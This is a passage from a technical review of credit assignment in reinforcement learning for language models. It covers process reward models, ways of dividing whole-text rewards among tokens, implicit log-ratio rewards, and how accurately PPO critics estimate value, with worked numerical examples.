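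Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each category. The first scored parts of sentences, the second whole sentences and the third the complete answer. PPO then trained the actor on a weighted sum of the scores. In human evaluations, its answers contained fewer errors than those of an actor trained on preferences between complete answers. Changing the weights changed the answers, for example by making them longer and more complete. The benefit could come from the separate categories as well as from the location of the marks. The labels served as rewards, so PPO's critic still had to learn how an early sentence would affect later ones.

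For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected PRM800K, about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Annotators labelled a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous. They stopped at the first error in a solution. They could label a valid step neutral if it was a poor suggestion, so an odd substitution might be labelled either positive or neutral. Under these instructions, annotators mainly judged whether a step was sound, with some room to judge whether it was likely to lead to a solution.

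A process reward model trained on these labels predicted the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. When the model chose among 1,860 solutions per problem on a set of competition problems, its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. A model trained only on whether final answers were correct reached 72.4%, and majority voting reached 69.6%. The two models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment with matched data. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to select solutions, not to train an actor, so the result doesn't show how well such labels would work as rewards or as targets for a critic.

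Even soundness is hard to judge consistently. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to find the earliest error in solutions to mathematics problems, and added annotators until three agreed. They discarded roughly 30% of the solutions because no three of five annotators agreed. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the solutions that are hardest to judge are probably missing. The task is harder still for an annotator who must also predict how an actor will continue.

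Models can label steps more cheaply than people can, but their labels may measure something different. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared human step labels with a language model's judgments and with Monte Carlo values, which come from completing each prefix several times. The model trained on human labels was best at finding errors, despite having the smallest training set, and the model trained on Monte Carlo values was worst. For example, a Monte Carlo value of 0.3 for the odd substitution is a correct value but misleading as a judgment of the mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the language model's judgments and the Monte Carlo values indicated the same error, about 40% of the data remained.

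Other methods avoid labelling parts. For example, *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) learns scores for short segments from preferences between whole responses.

### Choosing a training target

The suitable use of a label depends on the question that the annotator answered:

| Question | Suitable use | When the label goes out of date |
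|---|---|---|
| Is this part sound? | Train a process reward model | When the standard of quality changes |
| How likely is the current actor to finish well? | Train the critic | When the actor changes |
| Was this step better than the actor's usual choice? | Weight the step's gradient directly, as in COACH | When the actor changes |
| How much did this step lose compared with the best choice? | Choose between steps, or add a reward with the best step fixed at zero | When the annotator learns of a better continuation |

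Most existing step labels belong in the first row. They are poor direct targets for a critic, because a sound beginning can have a low value if the actor cannot finish it. A critic can still learn from them indirectly if they are used as step rewards and the critic predicts the sum of those rewards and the final reward. However, the actor may then exploit the step rewards.

A critic needs answers to the second question, but people would struggle to give them because they would have to know the actor's abilities, and their answers would soon be out of date. For tasks with a checkable answer, having the actor complete the prefix many times measures the value directly. If only people can judge the result, they can score the completions, as they already do for reward models. Comparing a sample of human forecasts with the results of these completions would also show whether annotators were predicting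 the actor's success or judging the text so far. Zhang recommends this kind of check for critics and process reward models too, since their scores are only proxies for a step's contribution until someone tests them against actual continuations.

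## Dividing a judgment of the whole text among its parts

People usually judge whole texts, so a typical reward model gives each text a single score. Several methods divide that score among the text's tokens or segments without collecting new labels. The parts usually serve as rewards, so the actor may maximize a total that differs from the original score. If the parts of every text add up to its original score, every policy keeps the same expected reward, so the best policy stays the same. The best policy also stays the same if the sum differs from the score by an amount that depends only on the prompt, as with potential-based shaping.

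### Predicting the return from every prefix

*RUDDER* (2018) developed this approach for tasks in which the reward arrives late. A recurrent network follows the sequence of states and actions and predicts the final return at every point. The reward for each step is the change in the prediction:

r̃ₜ = Ĝ(sₜ₊₁) − Ĝ(sₜ)

According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which restates RUDDER's method, training minimizes the squared error of the last prediction plus a weighted average of the squared errors at all prefixes. The prediction before the first step counts as 0, and the intermediate predictions cancel, so the rewards add up to the last prediction. That prediction may be wrong, so RUDDER adds a correction that makes the total equal the actual return, which preserves the best policy.

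In the two-step problem, an exact network would predict 0.8 after a sound step and 0 after a wrong answer. RUDDER would then give the two steps rewards of +0.8 and −0.8, which add up to the actual reward of 0. These match the advantages of +0.3 and −0.8, except that the first reward also includes the starting value of 0.5. RUDDER's network is close to a critic trained on observed returns, but RUDDER uses the changes in the network's predictions as rewards. If the predictions are exact, the remaining rewards average zero at every point after the first step, so each step can be credited with its own reward alone.

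### Attention weights and prefix scores

In RLHF, a reward model already exists, and two methods extract more from it than a single score. Most reward models are transformers, which compute attention weights that determine how much information each token contributes. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights to divide the score:

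r̂ₜ = αₜ r(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the score of the finished text and αₜ is the weight of token t. The method takes the attention weights from the reward model's last layer, averages them over that layer's attention heads, and rescales them to add up to 1 over the generated tokens, so the rewards add up to the original score. A developer can also divide only a fraction of the score this way and give the rest to the last token, which leaves the total unchanged. The method needs almost no extra computation.

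Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead apply the reward model to every prefix and reward each token for the change in score:

r̃ₜ = r(x, y up to token t) − r(x, y up to token t − 1)

The token rewards sum to r(x, y) − r(x, nothing), the score of the finished text minus the score of the prompt alone. RED is therefore a form of potential-based shaping, with the prefix score as the potential, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

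Suppose someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and the actor answers "Sure! In Rome". With invented weights and scores, the two methods divide the credit as follows:

| Token | Attention weight | Attention-based reward | Score of the prefix | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Prompt alone) | – | – | 0.2 | – |
| Sure | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| ! | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| In | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
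| Rome | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Sum | 1.0 | −1.0 | – | −1.2 |

Attention weights are never negative, so every reward has the same sign as the score of the whole text. "Sure" loses 0.2 because a later word is wrong. Using the changes in score instead puts the entire loss on "Rome" and gives the friendly opening a small reward.

Chan and colleagues argue that their method is also potential-based shaping. Their potential is the final score times the attention accumulated so far. Both factors depend on the rest of the text, but the theorem of Ng and colleagues requires a potential that depends only on the prefix. The method still leaves the best policy unchanged, because each text's total reward stays the same.

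Attention-based credit can make an individual update favor a worse answer. PPO weights each token by the rewards from that token onwards, because it assumes that a token cannot affect the rewards of earlier tokens. With attention-based credit, a token can affect them by changing how the score is divided. Suppose the actor could end its answer with "Paris", for a score of 1.0 and an attention weight of 0.3 on that word, or with "France", for a score of 0.8 and a weight of 0.6. If the method divides the whole score, the last token receives 0.3 for "Paris" and 0.48 for "France". Training would favor "France" at that position, even though the answer with "Paris" has the higher score, because most of the credit for "Paris" goes to earlier words.

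### Whether a reward model can score an unfinished text

The main objection to RED is that a reward model trained only on finished texts may give meaningless scores to prefixes. It might, for example, treat "Sure! In" as a finished answer that breaks off mid-sentence. If it scores that prefix −0.9 instead of 0.6, "In" receives −1.5 and "Rome" only −0.1. The rewards still sum to −1.2, but nearly all the penalty for the error now falls on "In", a harmless preposition.

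Two results are good evidence that reward models misjudge prefixes. In the reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, the reward model's outputs were mostly negative. Hu and colleagues got much worse text when a reward model guided their actor.

RED can tolerate these errors better than guidance can. At λ = 1, the rewards from "Rome" onwards add up to the final score minus the score of "Sure! In". The score of that prefix doesn't depend on the next word, so, like any other baseline, it doesn't bias the update. At lower values of λ, errors in the prefix scores can bias the update, but a critic can correct for them by learning to predict the remaining shaped rewards. An exact critic would make the prefix scores irrelevant. This also limits how much RED can help, because good prefix scores improve the update only to the extent that the critic is imperfect.

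Li and colleagues tested RED on three actors with seven or eight billion parameters. In question answering, RED achieved higher reward scores and GPT-4 ratings than ordinary PPO, without retraining the reward model. The gains were smaller with a method that uses other sampled answers as the baseline instead of a critic. These results show that the prefix scores can be useful in training, but they don't establish that each token received the right credit.

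Attention-based credit did worse than ordinary PPO in the same test. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights do not fully capture which tokens determine the reward model's score. The error in PPO's updates could also explain the result.

### Rewards for segments and spans

Another answer to the objection is to train a model from the start to score parts. Yin and colleagues learn segment scores from preferences between whole responses. They point out that a token such as "Brit" or "ce" has little meaning by itself. They start a new segment wherever a language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, reasoning that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one.

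Their reward model gives each segment a score rₖ. During training, the score of a response with K segments is the average:

e(x, y) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

The Bradley-Terry formula compares these averages for the preferred and the rejected response, but PPO trains the actor to maximize the sum of the segment scores, minus the KL penalty. The average and the sum can rank responses differently. Three segments that score 1 each have an average of 1 and a sum of 3, while six segments that score 0.6 each have a lower average but a sum of 3.6. The segment scores therefore do not add up to the learned score of the whole response, and the best policy under the sum can differ from the best policy under the average.

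Yin and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each segment's score with those of other segments at a similar relative position. They subtract the mean score at that position and divide by the standard deviation, estimating both with a regression on the logarithm of the position. A typical extra segment then receives a reward near zero, but a slightly better one still adds to the total. Finally, they divide each segment's reward equally among its tokens. On three benchmarks for chat models, their actors performed competitively with actors trained on whole-text and token-level rewards.

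A language model can also identify the important parts in words. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*, give a frozen language model a description of the task, a few examples, the actor's text and sometimes its score. Despite the title, this model is not a critic in the usual sense, because it judges the finished text and does not estimate future reward. Each token in a passage that it identifies as good receives +1, and each token in a bad passage −1. The total reward is

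R = α₁ · (original score) + α₂ · (sum of the token marks)

In one of the paper's examples, from a task that rewards positive sentiment, a film review praises "breathtaking visuals" but complains that the "story falls flat". The original score is −2. The two words of praise receive +1 each and the three words of complaint −1 each, which adds up to −1. With the paper's settings of α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.2, the total is 1 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−1) = −2.2.

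The marks are added to the score, so they need not sum to it, and they can change which policy is best. Ten more words of praise would earn 2 points even if they left the original score unchanged. In experiments with GPT-2 as the actor and GPT-3.5 as the judge, the share of positive continuations after negative prompts rose from 54.1% with PPO to 59.1% with the marks, and the text was about as fluent. A different sentiment classifier from the one used in training measured these shares, so the improvement extended beyond the score that the actor was trained to maximize.

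### Credit within a chain of reasoning

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, adapt RUDDER to long chains of reasoning. Monte Carlo values are too expensive for this purpose. In one of their analyses, those for 30 competition problems, with up to 40 segments each, took 100 GPU-hours. RREDCoT generates no extra text and trains no second network. It uses the actor's own probabilities for a reference answer y* and a reference solution u*, and gives segment t a share proportional to

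σₜ ∝ [p(y* | sₜ₊₁) − p(y* | sₜ)] + [p(u* | sₜ₊₁) − p(u* | sₜ)]

The first bracket is the change in the probability that the actor would give the correct answer if it stopped reasoning at that point. The second is the change in the probability that it would write out the reference solution. The method then multiplies the advantage of the whole text by the share.

The second bracket is a poor estimate of value when a problem has several very different solutions. If the actor makes progress on a valid proof that doesn't resemble the reference, the probability of the reference solution may fall. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could then be nonsensical, but expect such cases to be rare in mathematics. RREDCoT also can't be used directly on problems with no available solution.

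They require the shares to add up to 1, so that the total reward is unchanged, and conclude from RUDDER's theorem that the best policy is preserved. But the theorem concerns total rewards, and this update weights each segment only by its own share, leaving out the shares of later segments. As at λ = 0, the average update is right only if the shares are accurate. In the main experiment, they divided the shares by the sum of their absolute values, so the shares add up to less than 1 when their signs differ.

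A four-billion-parameter model trained with RREDCoT averaged 74.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for GRPO. It scored higher on four of them and slightly lower on the fifth. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, but RREDCoT needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, so GRPO might have closed some of the gap if given the same amount of computation.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also compared several ways of measuring a segment's importance. The shares from their own method agreed best with Monte Carlo values, especially late in the text. Another method, which removes a segment and measures the effect on the actor's output, agreed closely with the size of the gradient instead. This suggests that it adds little to what ordinary training already does, and they suspect the same of attention weights. However, their measurements used the actor, whereas Chan and colleagues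 use the attention of a reward model, which has learned something about quality.

### Rewards from the ratio of two language models

Implicit rewards come from comparing the probabilities that two language models assign to the same token:

rₜ = β log(π_φ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ))

The reference model π_ref stays fixed, while π_φ is trained on judgments of whole texts. The expression looks like the KL penalty, but here a higher ratio indicates better quality.

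Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain why this ratio can act as credit for a token. Let π* be the best policy under a reward with a KL penalty, and let V* be its value, including future penalties. For that policy,

β log(π*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

The log-ratio is the token's reward plus the change in value, which is potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. Over a whole text, the log-ratios add up to the total reward minus V*(s₀), so the best policy stays the same.

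In the two-step problem, suppose the original actor is the reference model and β is 1. V* is then 0.62 at the start and 0.86 after a sound step. If a wrong answer follows the sound step, the log-ratios are +0.24 and −0.86, close to the ordinary advantages of +0.3 and −0.8. The log-ratios add up to −0.62, which is the reward of 0 minus the starting value.

This result applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO uses the sum of log-ratios as a response's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so V*(s₀) cancels. Training on whole responses therefore also produces a score for every token, and these token scores are correct if the trained model is the best policy for the reward behind the preferences.

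Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, extend the argument to other training methods, including ones that need only a label of correct or incorrect for each answer. They define the score of a whole text as r_φ(y) = β log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)) and show that the log-ratios up to token t add up to

qₜ = β log E[exp(r_φ(y) / β)]

where the expectation is over completions of that prefix by the reference model. The proof is short. Inside the expectation is the ratio π_φ(y) / π_ref(y), and its average over the reference model's completions is the ratio for the prefix alone, because the probabilities that π_φ gives to all possible completions add up to 1.

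qₜ lies between the average and the best score of the completions, approaching the average when β is large and the best when β is small. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.05, qₜ would be 0.99 after a sound step with an ordinary value of 0.8, and 0.92 after a flawed step with an ordinary value of 0.2. It also describes completions by the reference model, which may differ greatly from those of the current actor.

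The identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it shows that the token scores are consistent with r_φ, the model's own score for whole texts, but not that they are accurate. If r_φ were right for every possible text, the prefix scores would be right too. But training covers a tiny fraction of possible texts, and many ways of dividing the credit fit those texts equally well.

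### Testing implicit rewards

Yuan and colleagues used their scores to choose the best of several solutions to mathematics problems. The scores outperformed a process reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels, even though producing those labels and training on them took about 39 times as much computation. Adding the step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used implicit rewards to train an actor. Their method, PRIME, checks the final answers in each batch and updates π_φ on the results before computing the token rewards. The reward model therefore keeps up with the actor without step labels. A token's advantage has two parts. One is the sum of the implicit rewards from that token onwards, after subtracting an average from each. The other is the reward for the final answer, compared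 with the rewards for the other answers in the group.

PRIME changes the original total by adding r_φ(y) to the outcome reward, so the best policy can change if r_φ ranks whole texts wrongly. Frequent updates to r_φ limit this problem, and Cui and colleagues found them essential. Subtracting an average from every token's reward also makes the total depend on the text's length.

A seven-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME for 240 steps averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when only final answers earned a reward. PRIME also reached the same training reward 2.5 times as fast. Cui and colleagues tried using the log-ratios as a value model too, but they worked better as rewards.

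These results show that implicit rewards can speed up training, but not that they identify the right tokens. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* tested whether they do more directly, by asking models to locate the first error in solutions from ProcessBench. Log-ratio models trained only on whole texts scored 25.4 and 27.8 on a combined measure of finding errors and recognizing correct solutions. A model that used the same kind of log-ratio but was trained to predict the final outcome from every prefix scored 39.1. Accuracy in choosing between finished solutions improved much less, from 25.1% and 26.3% to 28.1%.

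This pattern fits the objection, since whole-text training is nearly sufficient for ranking whole texts but leaves the credit for individual parts poorly determined. The evidence is imperfect because the models had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the new version also divided each prefix's score by its length and required a margin between good and bad prefixes. The remedy also makes the method close to an ordinary critic, which learns from the final outcome at every prefix.

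*MT-RewardTree* (2025) also found that, in machine translation, implicit rewards from DPO matched preferences between individual tokens 66% of the time, and those from another training method 64%. Guessing would give 50%. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) concludes that log-ratios generalize less well than reward models with their own output layer because they rely more on superficial token features. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) attributes part of the problem to noise from deriving many token rewards from one outcome.

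### Deriving values from the actor itself

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, use the actor itself as the trained model in the ratio. They define the advantage of a token as

Aₜ = β log(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)) − β KL(sₜ)

where KL(sₜ) is the KL divergence between the actor and the reference model at that prefix. The divergence is the average of the log-ratio over the actor's choices, so subtracting it makes the advantages at each prefix average to zero, as true advantages do. It appears here, but not in the formula of Rafailov and colleagues, because VIMPO's values leave out the penalties.

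The final reward enters through a separate loss:

L = ½ (Σₜ Aₜ − (R − R̄))²

R̄, the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, estimates the starting value. The loss thus trains the parts to add up to the outcome minus the starting value, as an exact critic's advantages would. A PPO update then uses each Aₜ individually.

The method preserves the best policy only in a limited sense. Kang and colleagues derive the formula from a policy that balances reward against the KL penalty at each token but ignores future penalties, so it is not quite the best policy for the usual penalized reward. The loss also constrains only the sum for each text, not how that sum is divided among the tokens. Because the PPO update reinforces tokens that the actor already favors more than the reference model does, it could amplify an early mistake in the division until the loss corrects it.

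With a four-billion-parameter actor, VIMPO averaged 39.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 37.4% for GRPO. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the training rewards at random, VIMPO averaged 35.9% after 200 steps and GRPO 32.2%. One possible reason for the wider gap is that an incorrect reward affects VIMPO's PPO update only indirectly. But each result comes from a single training run, and the study doesn't compare VIMPO with a learned critic.

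Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, calculate a different ratio, between a token's probability when the model has been given the correct answer and its probability without it. They treat the logarithm of this ratio as evidence about whether the text will succeed, and add it to a running total that they convert into a probability of success. Each token's advantage is the change it makes in that probability. If the ratios were exact, the advantages would add up to the outcome minus the starting probability. In 200 solutions to mathematics problems, the actual sums were further from this value in longer solutions, because small errors in the ratios accumulate.

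## Errors in learned value estimates

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a critic is accurate. If the critic estimates 0.7 for a prefix and the answer is wrong, the estimate may still be exact, because at that value three in ten completions are expected to fail. Researchers check the estimate by comparing it with the prefix's Monte Carlo value, the average reward over many completions by the actor.

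### Checking a critic with repeated completions

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated the value of each prefix by averaging the rewards of 256 completions. When rewards are 0 or 1, an average over K completions has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/K), where V is the prefix's true value. This is about 0.03 for V = 0.5 and K = 256. The change in value from a step is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is higher, about 0.04. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a solution barely change the chance of success, so the difference often doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt.

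The checks also take a lot of computation. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needed about 5.9 million completions to evaluate two critics at five stages of training.

A Monte Carlo value depends on how the actor generates the completions. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, allowed each completion 8,192 new tokens, the limit for an entire answer during training. When a completion started near the end of an answer, the actor therefore had more tokens left to finish than it would have had in training. Zhang adds that feeding a prefix back into a model does not restore the exact internal state in which the model wrote it, and that this adds noise. Neither effect is likely to explain errors as large as those the checks have found.

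### What explained variance misses

During training, developers usually monitor a cheaper statistic called explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − Var(target − V̂) / Var(target)

Explained variance is 1 if the critic predicts its training target perfectly and 0 if it does no better than a constant. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that when the target is the actual outcome and λ = 1, the advantage is the outcome minus the estimate, so explained variance measures how much the critic reduces the variance of the advantages. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *EVPO* that a negative value means the critic is a noisier baseline than the average reward. When they added random noise to a trained critic's estimates in a small game, the actor's performance fell steadily as the noise increased.

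Even an exact critic has an explained variance well below 1, because the outcome also depends on text that has not yet been generated. After the first step of the two-step problem, the variance of the outcome is 0.25 and the variance of the outcome minus the exact value is 0.16, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36.

An explained variance close to 1 can be a warning sign. In many programs λ is below 1 for the critic's target too, so the target includes the critic's own later estimates. Suppose each step of the two-step problem is hundreds of tokens long and the critic has the values backwards, estimating 0.4 throughout the second step if the first step was sound and 0.6 if it was flawed. With λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens remaining, the outcome makes up about 0.6% of the target and the critic's estimates make up the rest. The targets are therefore very close to the critic's current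 estimates, and its explained variance is 0.999 when measured against those targets but −0.28 when measured against the actual outcomes.

Qi and colleagues observed that with λ = 0.99, explained variance against the bootstrapped target quickly approached 1 while the actor's training remained unstable.

Accurate targets do not remove all of a critic's errors. The PPO critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested explained 70% to 90% of the variance in Monte Carlo values but were poor at comparing steps. Differences in difficulty between problems could account for both results. Suppose values are around 0.9 for easy problems and 0.1 for hard ones, and move up or down by 0.1 within each answer. A critic whose estimates depended only on difficulty would explain 94% of the variance, yet it would give every step of an answer the same value.

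### Replacing the critic with Monte Carlo values

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. To test how well the critic ranked steps, they had the actor write five possible next steps from the same prefix, then checked whether the step the critic rated highest was also the one with the highest Monte Carlo value. For most of training, PPO's critic picked that step only slightly more often than the 20% expected from guessing.

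The critic's individual estimates were also poor. With the larger model on the harder problems, the share of estimates within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo value started low and rose to about 65%. The critic mistook some hopeless prefixes for promising ones, and vice versa. Its errors grew as a solution went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorized common openings and could not generalize to later steps, which vary more.

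Their method, VinePPO, has no critic. The actor generates nine completions from the start of each reasoning step and nine from its end. Every token in the step receives the same advantage, which is the average reward from the end minus the average reward from the start. This is the λ = 0 formula with Monte Carlo values in place of a critic's estimates. The averages are noisy, but each is correct in expectation, so they do not bias the gradient even with one completion per prefix. About 70% to 90% of them fell within 0.05 of the more precise value. Nine completions can be this accurate only because, for many prefixes, almost all completions succeed or almost all fail.

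VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO with both models on both problem sets. On the harder set, each training step took 380 seconds with the smaller model, compared with 80 for PPO, and 583 seconds with the larger one, compared with 312. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger. It also saved the 112 gigabytes of memory needed to train a seven-billion-parameter critic.

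This is strong evidence that better value estimates improve training, because VinePPO used settings that the researchers had tuned for PPO. PPO's critic mainly failed to remove noise, rather than pushing the updates in the wrong direction, because PPO ran at λ = 1, where the critic's errors cancel out of the average update.

The answers in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. An answer with ten steps needs about 90 completions, each about half as long as the answer on average, so the actor generates roughly 45 times the answer's length in extra text. If an answer is ten times as long and its steps stay the same length, the extra text grows a hundredfold. A learned critic avoids the need for this extra text, but it has to work on long answers.

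Wang and colleagues found that PPO's critic often misjudged whether a stretch of text raised or lowered the chance of success. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on answers of up to 8,192 tokens and measured Monte Carlo values at nine points along each answer. Between neighboring points, the critic's estimate moved in the right direction 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one answer, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's estimate rose by about 4. Noise in the Monte Carlo values doesn't explain the result. In a separate test with a fixed actor, a standard critic was right 50.5% of the time, and only 51.2% when the researchers left out changes too small to measure reliably.

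### Why answers became shorter

Critic errors can ruin training on long reasoning. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the usual PPO recipe from RLHF, which initializes the critic from a reward model and sets λ to 0.95. The actor's answers soon became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high school competition.

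Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to two faults, one of which is initializing the critic from a reward model. Reward models tend to give unfinished answers low scores, so the critic's value estimates rise at almost every token. The researchers found that advantages were most inflated for early tokens, and they argue that this biased the actor toward short answers.

The residual formula suggests a more direct reason. Suppose the true value is 0.5 at every prefix, but the critic's estimate climbs evenly from −0.5 at the start to 0.5 after 1,000 tokens. Halfway through, where the estimate is 0, a token that continues the answer gets an advantage of about 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = +0.02 at λ = 0.95. A token that ends the answer there gets the outcome minus the estimate of 0. Even if stopping early halves the chance of success to 0.25, that advantage averages +0.25, so the actor learns to stop.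 A uniformly optimistic critic has the opposite effect and makes answers longer.

The other fault keeps the critic from correcting its initial bias. When the critic's target uses λ = 0.95 and 1,000 tokens remain, the outcome has a weight of less than 10⁻²², so at early prefixes the critic learns almost entirely from its own biased estimates.

VC-PPO, a method from Yuan and colleagues, makes two changes to PPO. One is to pretrain the critic before reinforcement learning begins, by holding the actor fixed and training the critic on the outcomes of the actor's answers. Early in reinforcement learning, the actor reached 30.1% when the critic had been pretrained for 100 steps, compared with 20.6% for 50 steps and 25.1% for 150. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower score at 150 steps to overfitting.

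They also set λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so its estimate at every prefix is trained toward the actual outcome, but keep λ at 0.95 or 0.99 for the actor's advantages. They reason that noise in the critic's targets averages out over many texts, whereas noise in the advantages directly affects the actor's update.

With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO solved 41.9% of the AIME problems and GRPO 35.8%. With twice the limit, the scores were 48.8% and 38.9%. The actor's λ mattered too:

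| λ for the actor (critic at λ = 1) | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

These results support some bootstrapping for the actor, contrary to the advice of Venkatraman and colleagues. But Yuan and colleagues' claim that any value function can be used here without adding bias holds only when the actor's λ is 1.

### Matching λ to the length of the answer

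A fixed λ treats short and long answers very differently. At 0.95, GAE's reach of about 20 tokens covers a fifth of a 100-token answer but only 0.2% of a 10,000-token one. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, therefore choose the actor's λ according to the answer's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α set to 0.05, λ is 0.8 for a 100-token answer, 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so GAE's effective lookahead is about 5% of the answer at any length.

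VAPO combines this rule with critic pretraining, separate values of λ and four other changes, some of which come from methods without a critic. Starting from a 32-billion-parameter model, Yue and colleagues obtained these scores on the 2024 AIME:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adapted λ | 45 |
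| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 50 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Three runs of the full VAPO method all peaked at 60 or 61. The ablations are good evidence that pretraining and separate values of λ prevent the collapse. The comparison with DAPO is weaker evidence for critics in general, because the two methods have other differences, such as VAPO's additional supervised training on correct answers.

Even with length-adapted λ, the critic's estimates still determine most of the credit. At α = 0.05, the outcome has a weight of less than 2% throughout the first four-fifths of an answer of any length. If VAPO's critic were as poor at following changes in value as the ones in the Monte Carlo checks, relying on it this much should do considerable harm. Yue and colleagues report no such check, so it is unclear whether their critic was better. In a small-scale test, Qi and colleagues found that a larger α of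 0.4 worked best, which gives the outcome a weight of about 8% even at the first token. Training with this setting was faster than with λ = 1 and avoided much of the decline on new problems that they had seen with a fixed λ of 0.99.

Later comparisons found little benefit from the complete VAPO recipe. Wang and colleagues measured average mathematics scores of 32.0 for VAPO and 34.6 for PPO with a four-billion-parameter model, and 37.6 for VAPO and 37.5 for PPO with an eight-billion-parameter model. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) obtained 45.3 for VAPO and 43.5 for PPO at the smaller size, and 47.6 for VAPO and 47.9 for PPO at the larger. The PPO baselines in both studies were stronger than the one that collapsed, and each already included one of VAPO's most important changes. Wang and colleagues trained their critics on actual outcomes, and Liang and colleagues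 pretrained every critic for 50 steps.

### Value flattening

Training on actual outcomes gives the critic an unbiased target, but its estimates can still vary too little within each answer. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. They measured Monte Carlo values at 19 points along each of 64 answers from a four-billion-parameter model. The values often rose or fell sharply between neighboring points, while the critic's estimates hardly changed.

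In the two-step problem, a flat critic would estimate 0.5 at every prefix. At λ = 0, the first step's weight is the change in the estimate, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the step gets no credit whether it is sound or flawed. At λ = 1, the weight is R − 0.5, the same as with an exact critic, because the true value at the start is also 0.5. Sound and flawed first steps then receive the correct averages of +0.3 and −0.3. For λ between 0 and 1, a sound first step receives 0.3λ on average. In a longer text, the credit shrinks by another factor of λ for every token between the step and the end.

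Li and colleagues explain the flattening partly by the critic's squared error. For a text with T prefixes, let vₜ be the critic's estimate at prefix t and v̄ the average estimate. Each error can be split in two:

vₜ − R = (v̄ − R) + (vₜ − v̄)

Squaring both sides produces a cross term, 2(v̄ − R)(vₜ − v̄). It adds up to zero over the text because deviations from an average always do. What remains is

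(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The first term on the right compares the average estimate with the outcome, and the second penalizes the spread of the estimates within the text. For any single text, the critic minimizes the loss by predicting R at every prefix, which makes the spread zero.

An exact critic can still have a lower loss than a flat one despite this penalty. In the two-step problem, the exact critic incurs a spread penalty of 0.0225 on every text, but its average loss is 0.205, compared with 0.25 for the flat critic, because its average estimate is closer to the outcome. However, the penalty applies within every text, whereas the critic can learn that one step is better than another only by comparing many texts. A critic that memorizes its training texts does not need to learn which steps are better.

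Li and colleagues also propose that errors arise because neighboring prefixes, which differ by a single token, are so similar. They found that these prefixes produce similar gradients, so training at every token repeats nearly the same update many times and pulls nearby estimates together. A critic that makes only one pass over each prefix may also be unable to compute some values, however it is trained.

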